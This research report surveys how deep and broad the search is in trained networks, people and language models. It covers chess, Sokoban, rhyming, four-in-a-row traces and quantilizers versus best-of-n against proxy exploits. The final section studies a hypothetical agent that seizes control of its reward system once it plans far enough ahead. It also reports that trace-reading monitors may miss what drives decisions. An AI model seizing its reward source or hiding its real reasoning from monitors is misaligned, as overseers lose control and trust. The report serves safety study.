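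Best-of-n has a similar limit, since drawing n candidates can make an action at most n times as likely. Among methods with the same limit, a quantilizer gets the highest expected score. In the example where one answer in 1,000 exploits the proxy, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 picks an exploit 1% of the time, about as often as best-of-ten. But its answers have an average true value of 1.69, compared with 1.47 for best-of-ten. The quantilizer looks like the more aggressive search by KL divergence (3.32 bits against 2.02), although its risk is about the same.

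The guarantee limits harm only relative to the baseline, so if the baseline already does a lot of harm, ten times that amount may be unacceptable. The risk also adds up over repeated decisions. A 1% chance of an exploit in each decision gives a 63% chance of at least one in 100 independent decisions. Someone also has to choose q without knowing how common the exploits are. In the same example, with q = 0.001, the top fraction would contain only exploits.

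## How deep and broad is the search found inside trained networks?

When training produces a search inside a network, researchers have to infer its depth and breadth from the network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input.

Researchers look for search inside trained networks mainly with two methods. One is to train a probe, a small model that predicts something, such as a future move, from the network's activations. This can show that the information is present. The other is activation patching, in which they replace some of the activations in one run with those from a run on a slightly different input and check how much the output changes. This can show that the network uses the information.

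### Future moves in a chess network

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied Leela's policy network without its tree search. The network has 15 layers. It keeps separate activations for each of the board's 64 squares, so they could look for information about a move in the activations for the square where the piece would land.

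The researchers wanted positions that are hard to judge at a glance. They started with 900,000 chess puzzles, each with one winning move, and dropped those that a weaker Leela network could solve and those that the main network failed, which left about 22,500. In one of them, White gives up a knight, Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn, and White then checkmates with a rook. The network receives only the starting position, but if it looks ahead, its activations should contain information about the rook move, the third ply.

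The patching test altered each position slightly, for example by removing a piece, in a way that had a large effect on the main network's choice but little effect on the weaker network's. It then copied activations from the altered position into the original run, one square at a time. At layer 10, patching the square where the third ply lands reduced the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Excluding the altered square and the first move's target, patching the most sensitive other square in each puzzle reduced the log odds by only 0.55 on average, enough to lower 50% to about 37%.

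The network's attention heads pass information between squares, and one head often passes it from the third ply's target square back to the first ply's. Setting that link to zero reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 links together had a much smaller effect. Other heads follow the legal moves of knights, bishops or rooks. When Jenner and colleagues blocked the heads that could register what a piece would attack after the third ply, the log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles whose lines continue beyond that ply.

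A probe also predicted the third ply's target square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on a network with random weights.

This is strong evidence that the network uses information about a later move to choose the present one. It isn't yet evidence of search, because the tests followed one line of play and didn't check whether the network compares it with others. The puzzles were also unusual. In 83% of them, the opponent's reply landed on the square the player had just moved to, usually to capture a sacrificed piece, compared with 47% before filtering. The effects were weaker in puzzles where the reply landed on a different square.

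### Longer lines and a second option

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the tests to the fifth and seventh plies. Probe accuracy fell with distance, and at the seventh ply it was low but still better than on a random network. Patching the fifth ply's square affected the choice of first move in most types of puzzle, but the size of the effect varied widely. It was strong when the opponent answered each move on the square the player had just moved to, and almost vanished when the player's third move instead landed on the square the opponent had just moved to. The seven-ply result is therefore a weak signal on certain lines and doesn't show how far the network looks in general.

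Cruz also tested breadth, using 609 puzzles with two roughly equal first moves, each of which the network gave a probability of about one half. If the network compares the lines that follow from these moves, damaging its information about how one line continues should make it choose the other more often. Patching the third ply of either line often had this effect.

That is the best evidence that Leela compares lines, although Cruz acknowledges that the experiments can't distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching. Two lines of three plies contain only six positions, while the tree searches in the previous section examined hundreds or thousands.

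Patching showed no significant direct role for the opponent's replies when they landed on different squares from the other moves in the line. This is weak evidence against search, even though minimax depends on replies. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the replies in these puzzles are mostly obvious, or that suppressing the opponent's best reply doesn't make the first move any worse. The second explanation is a good one, because removing an opponent's option can never lower a move's value under minimax.

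### When the network finds the right move and plays another

The look-ahead doesn't always decide the move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move Leela's network would choose if its processing stopped after each layer. They found 8,648 difficult puzzles in which an intermediate layer gave the right move but the final output did not. Almost half of these puzzles end in checkmate.

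The earlier look-ahead tests gave the same pattern on these puzzles, which the network fails to solve, with somewhat smaller effects. A probe could read the third ply with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for puzzles the network solves. The look-ahead was apparently working, but something in the last layers outweighed it. In 87% of the puzzles the right line involved a sacrifice, and in 68% the network played a quiet move instead.

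Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the network had learned to prefer safe play. They shifted the activations at layer 13 so that it put less weight on the opponent's threats, and it then solved 71.7% of these puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the change raised the solve rate from 88.6% to 92.4%, with 519 puzzles gained and 129 lost. Some of the gained puzzles had not previously been solved at any layer, so the change did more than let the network output answers it had already found. It also made the network more willing to take risks, which helps in solving puzzles.

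The result still matters for measuring search strength, because a network can look three plies ahead, find a forced win and then play a different move. The depth of its look-ahead therefore doesn't determine how much the look-ahead improves its play.

### How a Sokoban network builds a plan

The most detailed account of a learned search comes from the puzzle game Sokoban. The player must push boxes onto target squares and can't pull them, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. In 2019 Arthur Guez and his co-authors trained a network to play by trial and error, without a built-in tree search or a model of the rules. The network is recurrent, meaning its activations carry over from one step to the next. It also runs its three layers three times before each move, so it can keep computing while the board stays the same.

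Guez's group tested whether extra computation helps by feeding the network the first position ten times. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports that this raised the solve rate by 4.7%, but doesn't specify whether that means percentage points. Taufeeque's 2024 work found that the network often pauses for a few steps before acting, and that its plan changes faster during those pauses. In 2025 Thomas Bush and his co-authors used probes to locate the plan, and found that changing it changed the network's behaviour. Based on how the plan developed, they suggested that the network searches from both the boxes and the targets.

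Taufeeque and colleagues then worked out much of how the weights do this, using a network of the same design. Its memory consists of 96 grids, called channels, each covering the whole board. In 59 of them, which the researchers call path channels, activation at a square represents a future movement from that square. For example, if the network plans to push a box down twice and then right twice, two squares are active in a "down" channel and two in a "right" channel. Most of the other channels represent the next action or the positions of objects, or have no role the researchers could identify.

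The network builds and revises such a plan as follows.

1. It activates a few squares next to each box, target and the player, which gives it the first pieces of possible paths.
2. Small grids of weights, the plan-extension kernels, copy the activation on to neighbouring squares. Some extend a path forwards from a box and others extend it backwards from a target. The kernels for going straight are stronger than those for turning, so a path mostly turns when it can't continue.
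3. Walls and targets contribute negative activation, which stops the path from growing through them.
4. Where two directions compete for the same square, their short-term channels suppress each other. The stronger one soon shuts the other down.
5. If a path hits a dead end, the negative activation spreads back along it through the same kernels. This weakens the path at the last junction, where another direction can now take over.

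In one 20×20 level, a path growing back from the target reaches a junction and goes straight on, because straight kernels are stronger. It meets a wall, turns, and meets another wall. Negative activation then travels back to the junction, and the path grows in the other direction and joins the path coming from the box. When the researchers forced the activation at the dead end to be positive, the network kept the bad path and tried to connect it through the wall.

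They tested the competition between routes in the same way. On a level with two equally good routes, normally only one is still active after a couple of steps. After they zeroed the weights connecting the two directions, both stayed active.

Some path channels predict movements up to about 10 steps ahead, and others predict roughly 10 to 50 steps ahead. The long-term channels are useful when two boxes have to cross the same square at different times, because they can store the later push without interfering with the earlier one. But a 50-step plan covers several boxes and the walking between them. The network, which had trained only on 10×10 boards, failed on a 40×40 version of the level above because a path's activation faded after 10–15 squares. Multiplying the weights that maintain the plan by a constant extended the path far enough for the network to solve the level, so even this limit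 on depth wasn't built into the design.

The best estimate of how much the plan contributes comes from an experiment that erased it. At each step, the researchers wiped the path channels' memory of earlier steps, which reduced the solve rate by 57.6%. Wiping the 37 other channels reduced it by 10.5%, and wiping 37 randomly chosen path channels reduced it by 41.3%. Wiping all the path channels is close to switching off a learned search, although the network can still start a new plan within each step.

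The weakest part of this search is its evaluation. Shorter paths are better because training penalized the network slightly for every step, but the path channels don't represent length. The network normally picks the shorter path because that path connects first. When Taufeeque and colleagues tested this by giving the network two unfinished paths, 13 and 7 squares long and each two squares from completion, it chose the longer one.

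The paper presents the network as a mesa-optimizer. The network generates paths, compares them and drops bad ones, which fits most of the 2019 definition. It is more debatable whether the network explicitly represents an objective, since its preference for short paths comes from how fast activation spreads rather than from a readable score.

They also tracked when the competition between directions appeared in training. An index of it jumped from −1 to +1 after about 19 million of 2 billion steps. The index reaches +1 as soon as each direction reinforces itself and suppresses the others, however slightly, and the weights kept growing long afterwards. The jump is therefore weak evidence about whether search strength rose suddenly.

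The main components also appeared in four other networks trained separately, but all five have the same design. The account doesn't explain what determines when the network switches from one box to another.

### Planning a word in a language model

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and researchers have asked whether it settles on later words in advance. In the best-known case, Jack Lindsey and his co-authors at Anthropic in 2025 gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and had it write the next line of the rhyme.

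Before the model had written any of the second line of a rhyming couplet, features (patterns of activation that researchers can match to a concept) for both "rabbit" and "habit" were active. By default the line ended "like a starving rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, it ended "a powerful habit" instead. So the model held two candidate endings about a line ahead, and the one it chose affected the words leading up to it.

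This doesn't happen in every model that can rhyme. Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, tried the same prompt on Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. It wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", which rhymes just as well. They counted a feature as evidence of planning only if it pointed to a later token and suppressing it early changed the next token, changed something in between, and removed the later token from the output. No feature passed. The features for "habit" affected the output only when the model was about to write that word.

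Gemma did sometimes plan ahead on programming tasks. In one, it had to sort a list of pairs by their second element, which in Python means writing an index of 1. A feature for that "1" was already active eight tokens earlier, while the model was producing a comma. Suppressing the feature made the model close the bracket, and the program failed. Gemma worked without a plan on other tasks, and even on neighbouring tokens of one program. Nainani and colleagues looked only at the features needed to recover at least 60% of each prediction, so they may have missed plans stored elsewhere.

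Model size seems to explain part of the difference. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) tested five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They counted a model as planning only if an internal representation caused the model both to write a particular later word and to prepare for that word.

The simplest task requires planning only one word ahead. To complete "Someone who handles financial records is", a model should write "an" because "accountant" comes next. All five models did well when the answer was "a". The two smallest wrote "a" every time, and only the 14-billion-parameter model got "an" right in more than 80% of cases. Removing the features for the planned word made the models worse at "an". Boosting those features fivefold helped on examples the models had failed, while boosting random features did not. The boost also worked in the models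 with 4 and 8 billion parameters, so these models seem to have a weak form of the mechanism.

Rhyming couplets gave a more mixed result. The largest model found a perfect rhyme about 60% of the time. It wrote most of the second line with little planning, then retrieved the rhyming sound from the end of the first line as it neared the end of the second. When Hanna and Ameisen replaced the features for that sound with those for another, the bigger models switched to the new rhyme in up to about 40% of cases. The words before the rhyme also changed, but not in ways that made the new rhyme easier to reach, so the models had a target sound but did not prepare for it. In the larger models, a few rare features did set up a short phrase, such as "in the night".

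*The Depth Ceiling* (2026) measured planning from models' behavior, by testing them on graph problems that require a given number of steps. Without examples or special training, Qwen 3-8B reached a planning depth of three and GPT-4o reached four. At five steps, GPT-4o and all the Qwen models did no better than chance. With worked examples in the prompt, GPT-5.4 succeeded at five steps but failed at eight. The size of the graph didn't explain the failures. This evidence suggests that larger and newer models plan deeper in their activations, but only by a few steps. Models that write out their reasoning don't face the same limit.

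Small models trained on one kind of task can keep track of more than one route. In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers either to continue sentences from an artificial grammar or to find paths through a graph. They then compressed the activations into short codes and measured how much information the codes from before the first output token contained about the codes at later tokens.

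In the grammar task, this information fell to about a fifth of its initial level within ten tokens. In path-finding, it didn't fade this way. On short paths, which have two nodes between start and goal, the early activations contained more information about the second node than about the first. That would make sense if the model worked backwards from the goal.

Each graph also had two correct paths and one decoy. When a model gave one correct path, its early activations contained more information about the other correct path than about the decoy, by a factor of 6 to 8 on short paths and 1.5 to 1.8 on long ones. This suggests a search breadth of at least two. But Ustaomeroglu and colleagues didn't intervene on the activations, so the models may not have used the information about the other path.

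### Why these depths aren't upper limits

A probe can only find what its designer trains it to predict. Jenner and colleagues looked for the third ply and found it. Cruz looked for the fifth and seventh and found traces of both. The signal became weak at the seventh ply, but the tests also stopped there. Longer puzzles are also scarcer, with about 2,200 for seven plies compared with 22,000 for the shorter lines. The chess probes learn to predict the best line of play, so they would miss a different line if the network were exploring one.

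Probes can also make a network seem to plan further ahead than it does. Hanna and Ameisen give the example of a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict many of its future tokens, although the task requires no planning. A powerful probe might also compute the answer itself from the activations it receives. The 15% result on a random network largely rules that out for Leela, since a random network's activations also depend on the position. In Sokoban, probes relied partly on channels that only correlate with the plan. Edits made through a probe for the player's movements redirected the network in 21% of cases, compared with 53% for direct edits to the path channels.

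A network may use a future move to choose its current one without having searched for it. It could store a familiar combination as a single unit, such as a knight sacrifice followed by a capture and a rook mate. The third ply would then be present in the activations, and deleting it would spoil the first move, even though the network never compared that line with another. Most of the evidence from Leela fits this kind of amortized computation. The puzzles with two good moves fit it less well, so they are more informative about search than the seventh-ply result.

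Researchers have studied breadth far less than depth. The breadth of two reported for Leela and the path-finding models partly reflects the experiments, which used problems with exactly two good answers. None of these studies tested whether the networks could handle five.

Researchers know least about heuristic quality. To measure it, they would have to find the score that a network gives each line internally and compare it with the line's true value. The closest figure comes from Leela's value network, which rated the position after the right move above the position after the move played in 97% of the puzzles where the final layers discarded the right move. But researchers had to give it those positions separately, so these ratings aren't the scores that the look-ahead uses. Without those scores, researchers can't use the earlier formulas to calculate the expected improvement from a given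 depth and breadth.

In the table, a blank means that these studies provide no measurement.

| System | Depth | Breadth | Evaluation | Causal evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leela policy network | 3 plies; 5 in some positions; weak signs of 7 | At least 2 lines | | Patching squares and cutting attention links changes the odds of the right move |
| Sokoban network | Up to about 50 steps | At least 2 paths for a box | Strength of activation, which ignores path length | Editing path channels redirects the network; wiping their memory cuts the solve rate by 57.6% |
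| Small path-finding transformers | Up to 4 intermediate nodes | At least 2 paths | | |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | About one line of verse | 2 rhymes | | Suppressing "rabbit" changes the line |
| Gemma-2-2B | 8 tokens in one program; none found in the couplet | | | Suppressing a feature changes the program |
| Qwen-3, 14 billion parameters | One word past the next; rarely more | | | Removing or boosting features changes "a" or "an" |
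| GPT-4o | 4 steps | | | |
| GPT-5.4, with examples | At least 5 steps, fewer than 8 | | | |

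## Which of the three matters most in people and in language models?

Depth, breadth and heuristic quality are hard to separate in chess, because strong players may be better at all three and language models have seen huge numbers of games in training. Several research groups have therefore used a simpler game, four-in-a-row on a 4 by 9 board. Two players take turns placing a piece on any empty square, and the first to line up four in any direction wins. The game has about 1.2 × 10¹⁶ unfinished positions, so no player can search it to the end in their head.

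### A program that makes people's mistakes

*Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023) presents a program that imitates how a particular person plays, including their mistakes. It scores a position by counting simple features, namely pieces near the centre, two in a row (with or without a gap), three in a row and four in a row, and giving each type a weight. It also adjusts the features of whoever moves next, because a player with three in a row can win immediately on their own turn, but the opponent can block it on theirs.

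To choose a move, the program goes through these steps.

1. It drops some features at random and ignores them for the whole search. This represents lapses of attention.
2. It scores the position after each legal move, adding a little random noise, and discards moves that score too far below the best one.
3. It takes the line that currently looks best for both sides and extends it by one ply, scoring and discarding moves in the same way.
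4. It carries the new scores back by minimax, which may make a different line look best.
5. It repeats steps 3 and 4. After each round there is a fixed chance that it stops and plays the move with the highest value.

Suppose Black has two candidate moves, with scores of 2.3 and 1.8. The program looks further into the first and finds a reply that lowers the move's score to 0.3, so it turns to the second. This method, called best-first search, can follow some lines much further than others.

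Ten adjustable numbers describe each player, including the feature weights, the threshold for discarding moves and the chance of stopping. Van Opheusden and colleagues fitted them to part of a player's games and then predicted the moves in the rest. In games between 40 people, the program predicted the player's exact move 40.8% of the time, far above chance. Versions that left out the tree search or never overlooked features did worse. In a separate experiment with ten players, eye tracking showed that people tended to look at the squares the program's search visited.

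The researchers then reduced the ten numbers to three metrics.

- **Planning depth** is the length of the line that the program considers best when it stops, averaged over 5,482 test positions.
- **Heuristic quality** is the correlation between the program's quick scores and the results of those positions under perfect play. It resembles the correlation r in the earlier best-of-n example.
- **Feature drop rate** is the probability of overlooking any given feature.

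None of these measures breadth. Planning depth partly reflects how much a person searches overall, rather than depth alone. It depends mainly on how soon the search stops, and a search that runs longer usually examines more alternatives as well as longer lines.

### What practice improves

Thirty people played against computer opponents in five sessions and gained 90 Elo points between the first and the last, enough to score about 63% against players of their original strength. Van Opheusden and colleagues attribute 36 points of the gain to deeper planning and 46 to fewer oversights, and estimate that slightly worse heuristic quality reduced it by 6.6. These figures add up to about 75, leaving about 15 points unexplained. The margins of error on the two gains, 11 and 12 points, are too wide to show which contributed more. The players moved slightly faster in later sessions, so they didn't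 plan deeper just by thinking for longer.

The metric for heuristic quality covers only the weights that players give to features they notice, so results based on it don't show that heuristic quality hardly matters. A player who misses a three-in-a-row misjudges the position just as badly as one who gives it the wrong weight. If heuristic quality is defined more broadly as how closely a quick estimate tracks the true value, making fewer oversights also improves it.

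Oversights can also narrow the search. If the program drops the feature that marks a winning move, it may score the move too low and discard it. The program needs these oversights mainly to explain why people miss immediate wins and fail to block immediate threats.

The weights can improve too if they start out poor. Van Opheusden and colleagues analysed 1,000 randomly chosen users of a mobile app who had each played at least 100 games. The table compares the change between their first and last blocks of 20 games with the change between the first and last laboratory sessions, both calculated from the fitted trends.

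| Change with practice | Laboratory, 30 players | Mobile app, 1,000 users |
|---|---|---|
| Playing strength | +86 Elo | +90 Elo |
| Planning depth | +1.0 ply | +0.9 plies |
| Feature drop rate | −4.8 percentage points | −2.1 percentage points |
| Heuristic quality | −0.03 | +0.05 |

The app users' heuristic quality started at 0.48 and rose by 0.05, roughly to the laboratory players' starting level of 0.53. This supports the researchers' suggestion that the laboratory players' weights were already about as good as they would get. The researchers expect heuristic quality to matter more in chess and Go, where many useful features aren't obvious to a beginner.

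### When deeper planning doesn't help

In another experiment, 30 people played with a limit of 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move. Their planning depth rose with the time allowed, but they didn't play any better. The computer opponents chose moves the same way under all three limits, so stronger opposition can't explain the lack of improvement. The fitted program's estimates suggest that people overlooked more features at the longest limit, which cancelled the benefit of deeper search. That explanation fits the results, but it relies on the same program that produced the depth estimates, and it isn't clear why people would overlook more when they have more time.

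The three metrics may also affect each other. Psychologists have long debated whether experts are strong because they recognize patterns or because they look further ahead. *Searching for answers* (Gobet and Waters, 2023) discusses the four-in-a-row study as a contribution to that debate. An earlier paper on chess, *Pattern recognition makes search possible*, defended a theory of expertise based on pattern recognition against one that emphasized search.

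Van Opheusden and colleagues tested 19 people who had completed the five sessions and 19 who had never played. Each person saw board positions for ten seconds, then rebuilt them from memory. The experienced players were better at reproducing the features that matter in the game. In one position, 84.2% of them correctly rebuilt a three-in-a-row, compared with 42.1% of the novices. The researchers suggest that people who see these features more clearly can evaluate more positions per second and therefore plan deeper. If so, some of the 36 points credited to planning come indirectly from better pattern recognition.

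*Disentangling the Component Processes in Complex Planning Impairments Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Lesions* (Holton, van Opheusden and colleagues, 2025) applied the same metrics to people with brain damage. Ten patients had damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area behind the forehead that researchers associate with planning. They played worse and overlooked more features than either eight patients with damage elsewhere or 30 healthy people.

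Planning depth and heuristic quality are harder to separate. The ten patients planned less deeply than the eight patients with other damage, but the difference from the healthy group was not statistically significant (p = 0.073). Their heuristic quality was not significantly worse than either group's, though the p-value against the healthy group was almost the same (p = 0.078). The study therefore gives good evidence that the ten patients made more oversights and weaker evidence that they planned less deeply, and its samples are too small to rule out a loss of heuristic quality.

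### Newcomers look one move ahead

All these players had at least some practice. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (Collins, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied people playing a game for the first time. The researchers designed 121 variants of games such as tic-tac-toe, with different boards and rules. In one experiment, 302 people played several of these games against one another, one round of each, making 9,892 moves.

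Collins and colleagues compared three programs as explanations of these moves. The first played at random. The second, the "Intuitive Gamer", searched only one ply deep and scored each move by how much it advanced the player's own goal and blocked the opponent's, which anyone can work out from the rules. The third, the "Expert Gamer", searched about five plies deep with a more sophisticated scoring rule, much like the program fitted to experienced players.

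The Intuitive Gamer explained people's moves best. On a typical move, it assigned about 1.7 times as much probability to the person's choice as the Expert Gamer did. It was the best explanation in 37 of the 41 games. Tic-tac-toe, which nearly everyone has played, was among the games where it did less well.

The comparison doesn't isolate depth, because the Expert Gamer also uses a different scoring rule. But Collins and colleagues tried deeper versions of their own program too. The shallow version fitted best early and midway through a game, and the deeper ones fitted about as well near the end. People may look further ahead when fewer moves are left to consider.

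This is hard to reconcile with the earlier estimates. The program of van Opheusden and colleagues estimated that app users searched more than five plies deep in their first 20 games, while the Intuitive Gamer looks only one ply ahead. People may start planning deeply after a few rounds, but part of the gap probably comes from how the two research groups estimate depth. Van Opheusden and colleagues note that their program stops at random and often keeps searching after its choice has settled. When they let it stop once further search was unlikely to change the move, the estimated depth fell, though it still increased with practice. They also caution that a depth of four to six plies doesn't mean people plan every move concretely, since they plan the later moves more loosely.

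People also adjust their depth to the problem. In *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving*, Eluchans, Lancia and colleagues (2025) asked people to collect every gem in a grid by tracing a path that visited no point twice. In some grids, players could simply head for the nearest gem each time. In others, doing so led to a dead end, and they had to plan up to eight gems ahead. The study compared the first attempts of 65 people with programs that planned between one and eight gems ahead. In each group of problems, the shallowest program that could solve them matched people best. A person's planning depth in one game is therefore not a fixed limit on how far they can plan.

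### Reading a search tree from text

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. In a board game, this reasoning may include passages such as "if I play here, they have to block there", so researchers can read at least part of the search directly instead of inferring it from the moves.

In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) had 27 language models play four-in-a-row against each other. They analyzed 9,696 full reasoning traces from 14 of the models, because the developers of the other 13 released only summaries.

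Chen and colleagues used another language model, GPT-5, to turn each trace into a tree of every first move the trace explicitly considered, any replies considered for that move, and so on. GPT-5 had to leave out squares that the trace mentioned only to describe the current board. The researchers checked its trees against 140 traces that a person had annotated. The maximum depth matched in 98.6% of them, the number of first moves in 87.9%, and the entire tree in 75%. Most mismatches were small.

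The trees were shallow. For each model, Chen and colleagues averaged the depth of the deepest line in every trace. These averages ranged from 1.00 to 3.48 plies, with a mean of 1.78 across models. The 140 hand-annotated traces contained 800 first moves but only 186 replies, so the models wrote down no reply to at least three quarters of the first moves they considered.

Models that wrote larger search trees won more games. Chen and colleagues separated the effects of depth and breadth (the number of first moves considered) and found that breadth predicted a model's win rate but depth did not. Considering more first moves has an obvious advantage on a board with up to 36 empty squares.

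However, this comparison has only 14 data points, and the models that searched more broadly also tended to search more deeply, so the two effects are hard to separate. Most of the models also looked so few plies ahead that any benefit from depth would have been hard to detect. We can't tell from this result what would happen if a language model reliably searched six plies.

One model, GPT-OSS-120B, played at both medium and high reasoning effort. At high effort it wrote larger search trees and won more often. Chen and colleagues take this as causal evidence that more search improves play, because the model was the same at both settings. The result is good evidence that more reasoning helps, but the extra text may also have helped the model read the board correctly, so the gain may not come entirely from search.

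### Whether the deeper moves affect the choice

A model can write down a long line of play without using it to choose a move. To test whether this happens, Chen and colleagues fitted different rules for choosing a move from a tree. All the rules used the same kinds of feature as the program for human players, but they scored different positions.

Suppose a trace contains two moves. Move A scores 3 immediately, but the trace includes a reply that lowers the score to −5. Move B scores 1, and the trace includes no reply to it.

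- The full-tree rule uses minimax on everything in the trace. It values A at −5 and B at 1, so it favours B.
- The myopic rule scores only the position right after each first move. It values A at 3 and B at 1, so it favours A.
- The discount rule mixes the two, giving the deeper score a weight γ between 0 and 1. It values A at 3(1 − γ) − 5γ = 3 − 8γ, so it favours A if γ is below 0.25 and B if γ is above it.

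The myopic rule predicted the actual moves better than the full-tree rule did for all 13 models with enough data. On turns where the two rules predicted different moves, only the myopic rule was right 1,236 times, and only the full-tree rule was right 512 times. In the discount rule, the best-fitting γ was close to zero for every model. For people, however, van Opheusden and colleagues had found that tree search predicted moves better than a single step of lookahead.

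The result was slightly less clear when Chen and colleagues repeated the analysis with a scoring rule that used 15 more general features, in case the original ones favoured shallow search. The myopic rule still fitted every model better than the full-tree rule, and γ was zero for ten of them. But γ was 0.21 for GPT-OSS-120B at high effort, 0.23 for DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking and 0.44 for GPT-OSS-120B at medium effort. A weight of 0.44 would change the preferred move in the example above, so we can't say that every model ignores the deeper moves entirely.

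The full-tree rule also has a disadvantage largely unrelated to depth. In the example, B comes out ahead partly because the trace never examines a reply to it. Most candidates in these traces have no listed replies, so minimax may penalize the moves a model examined most carefully, which are often the ones it plays. A model that used its deeper analysis in some other way could then look myopic. Chen and colleagues showed that their method can usually tell the two rules apart in simulated data, but that doesn't rule out a third way of using the tree.

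The myopic rule is also less short-sighted than its name suggests. It scores a position in which the opponent is about to move, so it can treat the opponent's open three-in-a-row as a serious danger without searching for the winning reply. Here, a good heuristic replaces a ply of search. The language models that gave more weight to the opponent's threats, relative to their own, won more games. This suggests that better scoring helps language models too, although Chen and colleagues didn't measure how closely the models' scores track the true values, which the researchers did measure for people.

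### Deleting parts of the reasoning

In a second test, which doesn't depend on any scoring rule, Chen and colleagues deleted selected paragraphs from the traces of three language models and had each model choose a move again from the remaining text. The model had to answer almost immediately, so it had little chance to redo the missing analysis. A move's branch is all the paragraphs that analyse it.

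| Paragraphs deleted | How often the move changed, in the three models |
|---|---|
| Final decision only | 0.0% to 2.1% |
| Final decision and the largest branch for a rejected move | 1.2%, 0.0%, 0.4% |
| Final decision and the whole branch for the chosen move | 32.0%, 38.8%, 60.2% |
| The same, but with first-move paragraphs restored | 4.1%, 2.5%, 4.5% |
| The same, but with paragraphs about replies restored too | 3.7%, 2.1%, 2.4% |

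The models use what they write, since deleting the analysis of the chosen move often changes the choice. But restoring only the paragraphs that mention no later moves almost always brings back the original choice, and restoring the paragraphs about replies as well makes hardly any difference.

The last row covers less than it might seem to, because Chen and colleagues restored paragraphs that mention only replies, not those that discuss longer lines or mix moves from several plies. The row above it is stronger evidence, since the models almost always made the same choice when all the deeper analysis of the chosen move was missing.

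This test has an important gap, because a restored paragraph that mentions only the first move could still include a verdict, such as "this move looks strong". If the model reached that verdict by looking several plies ahead, the paragraph would keep the result of the deeper search even though the search itself had been removed. A cleaner test would delete the verdicts too, or change a deeper line so that it leads to a loss and check whether the model chooses a different move.

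### Displayed and effective depth

These experiments suggest distinguishing displayed depth, which is how far ahead a system's visible reasoning goes, from effective depth, which is how far ahead it looks in a way that affects its choice. A model that writes out six plies but chooses its move based only on the position right after it has a displayed depth of six and an effective depth of one. Search strength depends on effective depth, because lookahead that never changes a decision can't improve it.

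Language models can also plan a few steps ahead in their activations without writing anything down, so their effective depth may be greater than the trace suggests. Chen and colleagues warn that people who monitor AI systems by reading their reasoning could miss what drives the systems' decisions. The length of a trace is therefore not a reliable measure of search strength.

Chen and colleagues suggest several reasons why language models might ignore their own lookahead. The attention mechanism may be bad at carrying values back through a tree spread over thousands of words. The models may have learned to look for obvious threats instead of using minimax. Or ignoring distant positions they can't predict reliably may help them, just as a shorter horizon helps a planner with an inaccurate model. Thinking takes effort, so people have a reason to stop when it doesn't help, whereas the models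 may face little pressure to leave out useless analysis.

The gap seems avoidable. Schultz and colleagues trained a board-game model on search trees, and it played better when it wrote larger trees. It had learned from examples in which the deeper evaluations mattered, and general-purpose models may rarely see such examples. Chen and colleagues propose training models with rewards for using deep lookahead as well as for getting the right answer.

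All this evidence about language models comes from one game. The 14 models with full traces also date from 2025 or earlier, so they don't represent the strongest systems of late 2026, whose developers often keep the full reasoning private.

The search depths reported for people and language models are less directly comparable than they appear. The 1.78 plies for language models come from their written traces, while the four to six plies for people come from a program fitted to their moves. People asked to think aloud might also mention only one or two plies. Researchers could make a fairer comparison by fitting the same program to the language models' moves alone, or by recording what people say while they choose a move.

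## Does any threshold of search strength mark dangerous optimization?

Some searches are too weak to do much harm. The question is how strong a search has to be before it becomes dangerous, meaning able to cause serious harm that others can't easily stop or undo. People who argue about this don't always mean the same claim, and there are at least three they could mean.

- The any-search claim: danger begins as soon as a system runs an internal search.
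- The fixed-strength claim: danger begins at some level of search strength that is the same for every system.
- The relative claim: danger begins at a level that depends on the task, the domain in which the system can act, and whoever is working against it.

The any-search claim is false. The chess program that compares three moves and castles is harmless, even though it counts as an optimizer under the yes-or-no definition from 2019. Under both of the other claims, a threshold exists, and there are good arguments for expecting one.

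### Plans that pay off late

An agent will choose some plans only if it looks far enough ahead. Suppose an agent earns 1 point a day for its assigned work. It could instead spend nine days taking control of the system that awards the points, earning nothing in that time, and then collect 10 points a day. It chooses whichever plan earns more points within its planning depth.

| Days the agent looks ahead | Points from assigned work | Points from taking control |
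|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9 | 0 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 11 | 11 | 20 |

An agent that does its work when it looks nine days ahead takes control when it looks eleven days ahead. The horizon effect, in which a search misses consequences beyond its depth, can make chess programs lose bishops, but here it protects people. The change comes without warning because increasing the depth up to nine days doesn't affect what the agent does.

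That is a real threshold, but its position depends on how long it takes to get control and how many points control brings. If getting control took 90 days, the agent would have to look more than 100 days ahead. If control brought 2 points a day instead of 10, it would have to look more than 18 days ahead. The threshold can also disappear if training has taught the agent that access to other systems is usually worth having. Its scoring rule then gives credit for the first step towards control, so looking one day ahead is enough. The example supports the relative claim and counts against a fixed threshold of search strength.

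### General-purpose search

Another argument for a threshold is that general-purpose search might be a capacity that a network either has or lacks. *What's General-Purpose Search* (John Wentworth, 2022) describes it as a procedure that takes any problem from a broad class and returns a plan that solves it. To get from Los Angeles to Seattle, for example, the procedure can look for a route to Sacramento and another from Sacramento to Seattle. Each is a smaller problem of the same kind, so the procedure can call itself to solve it.

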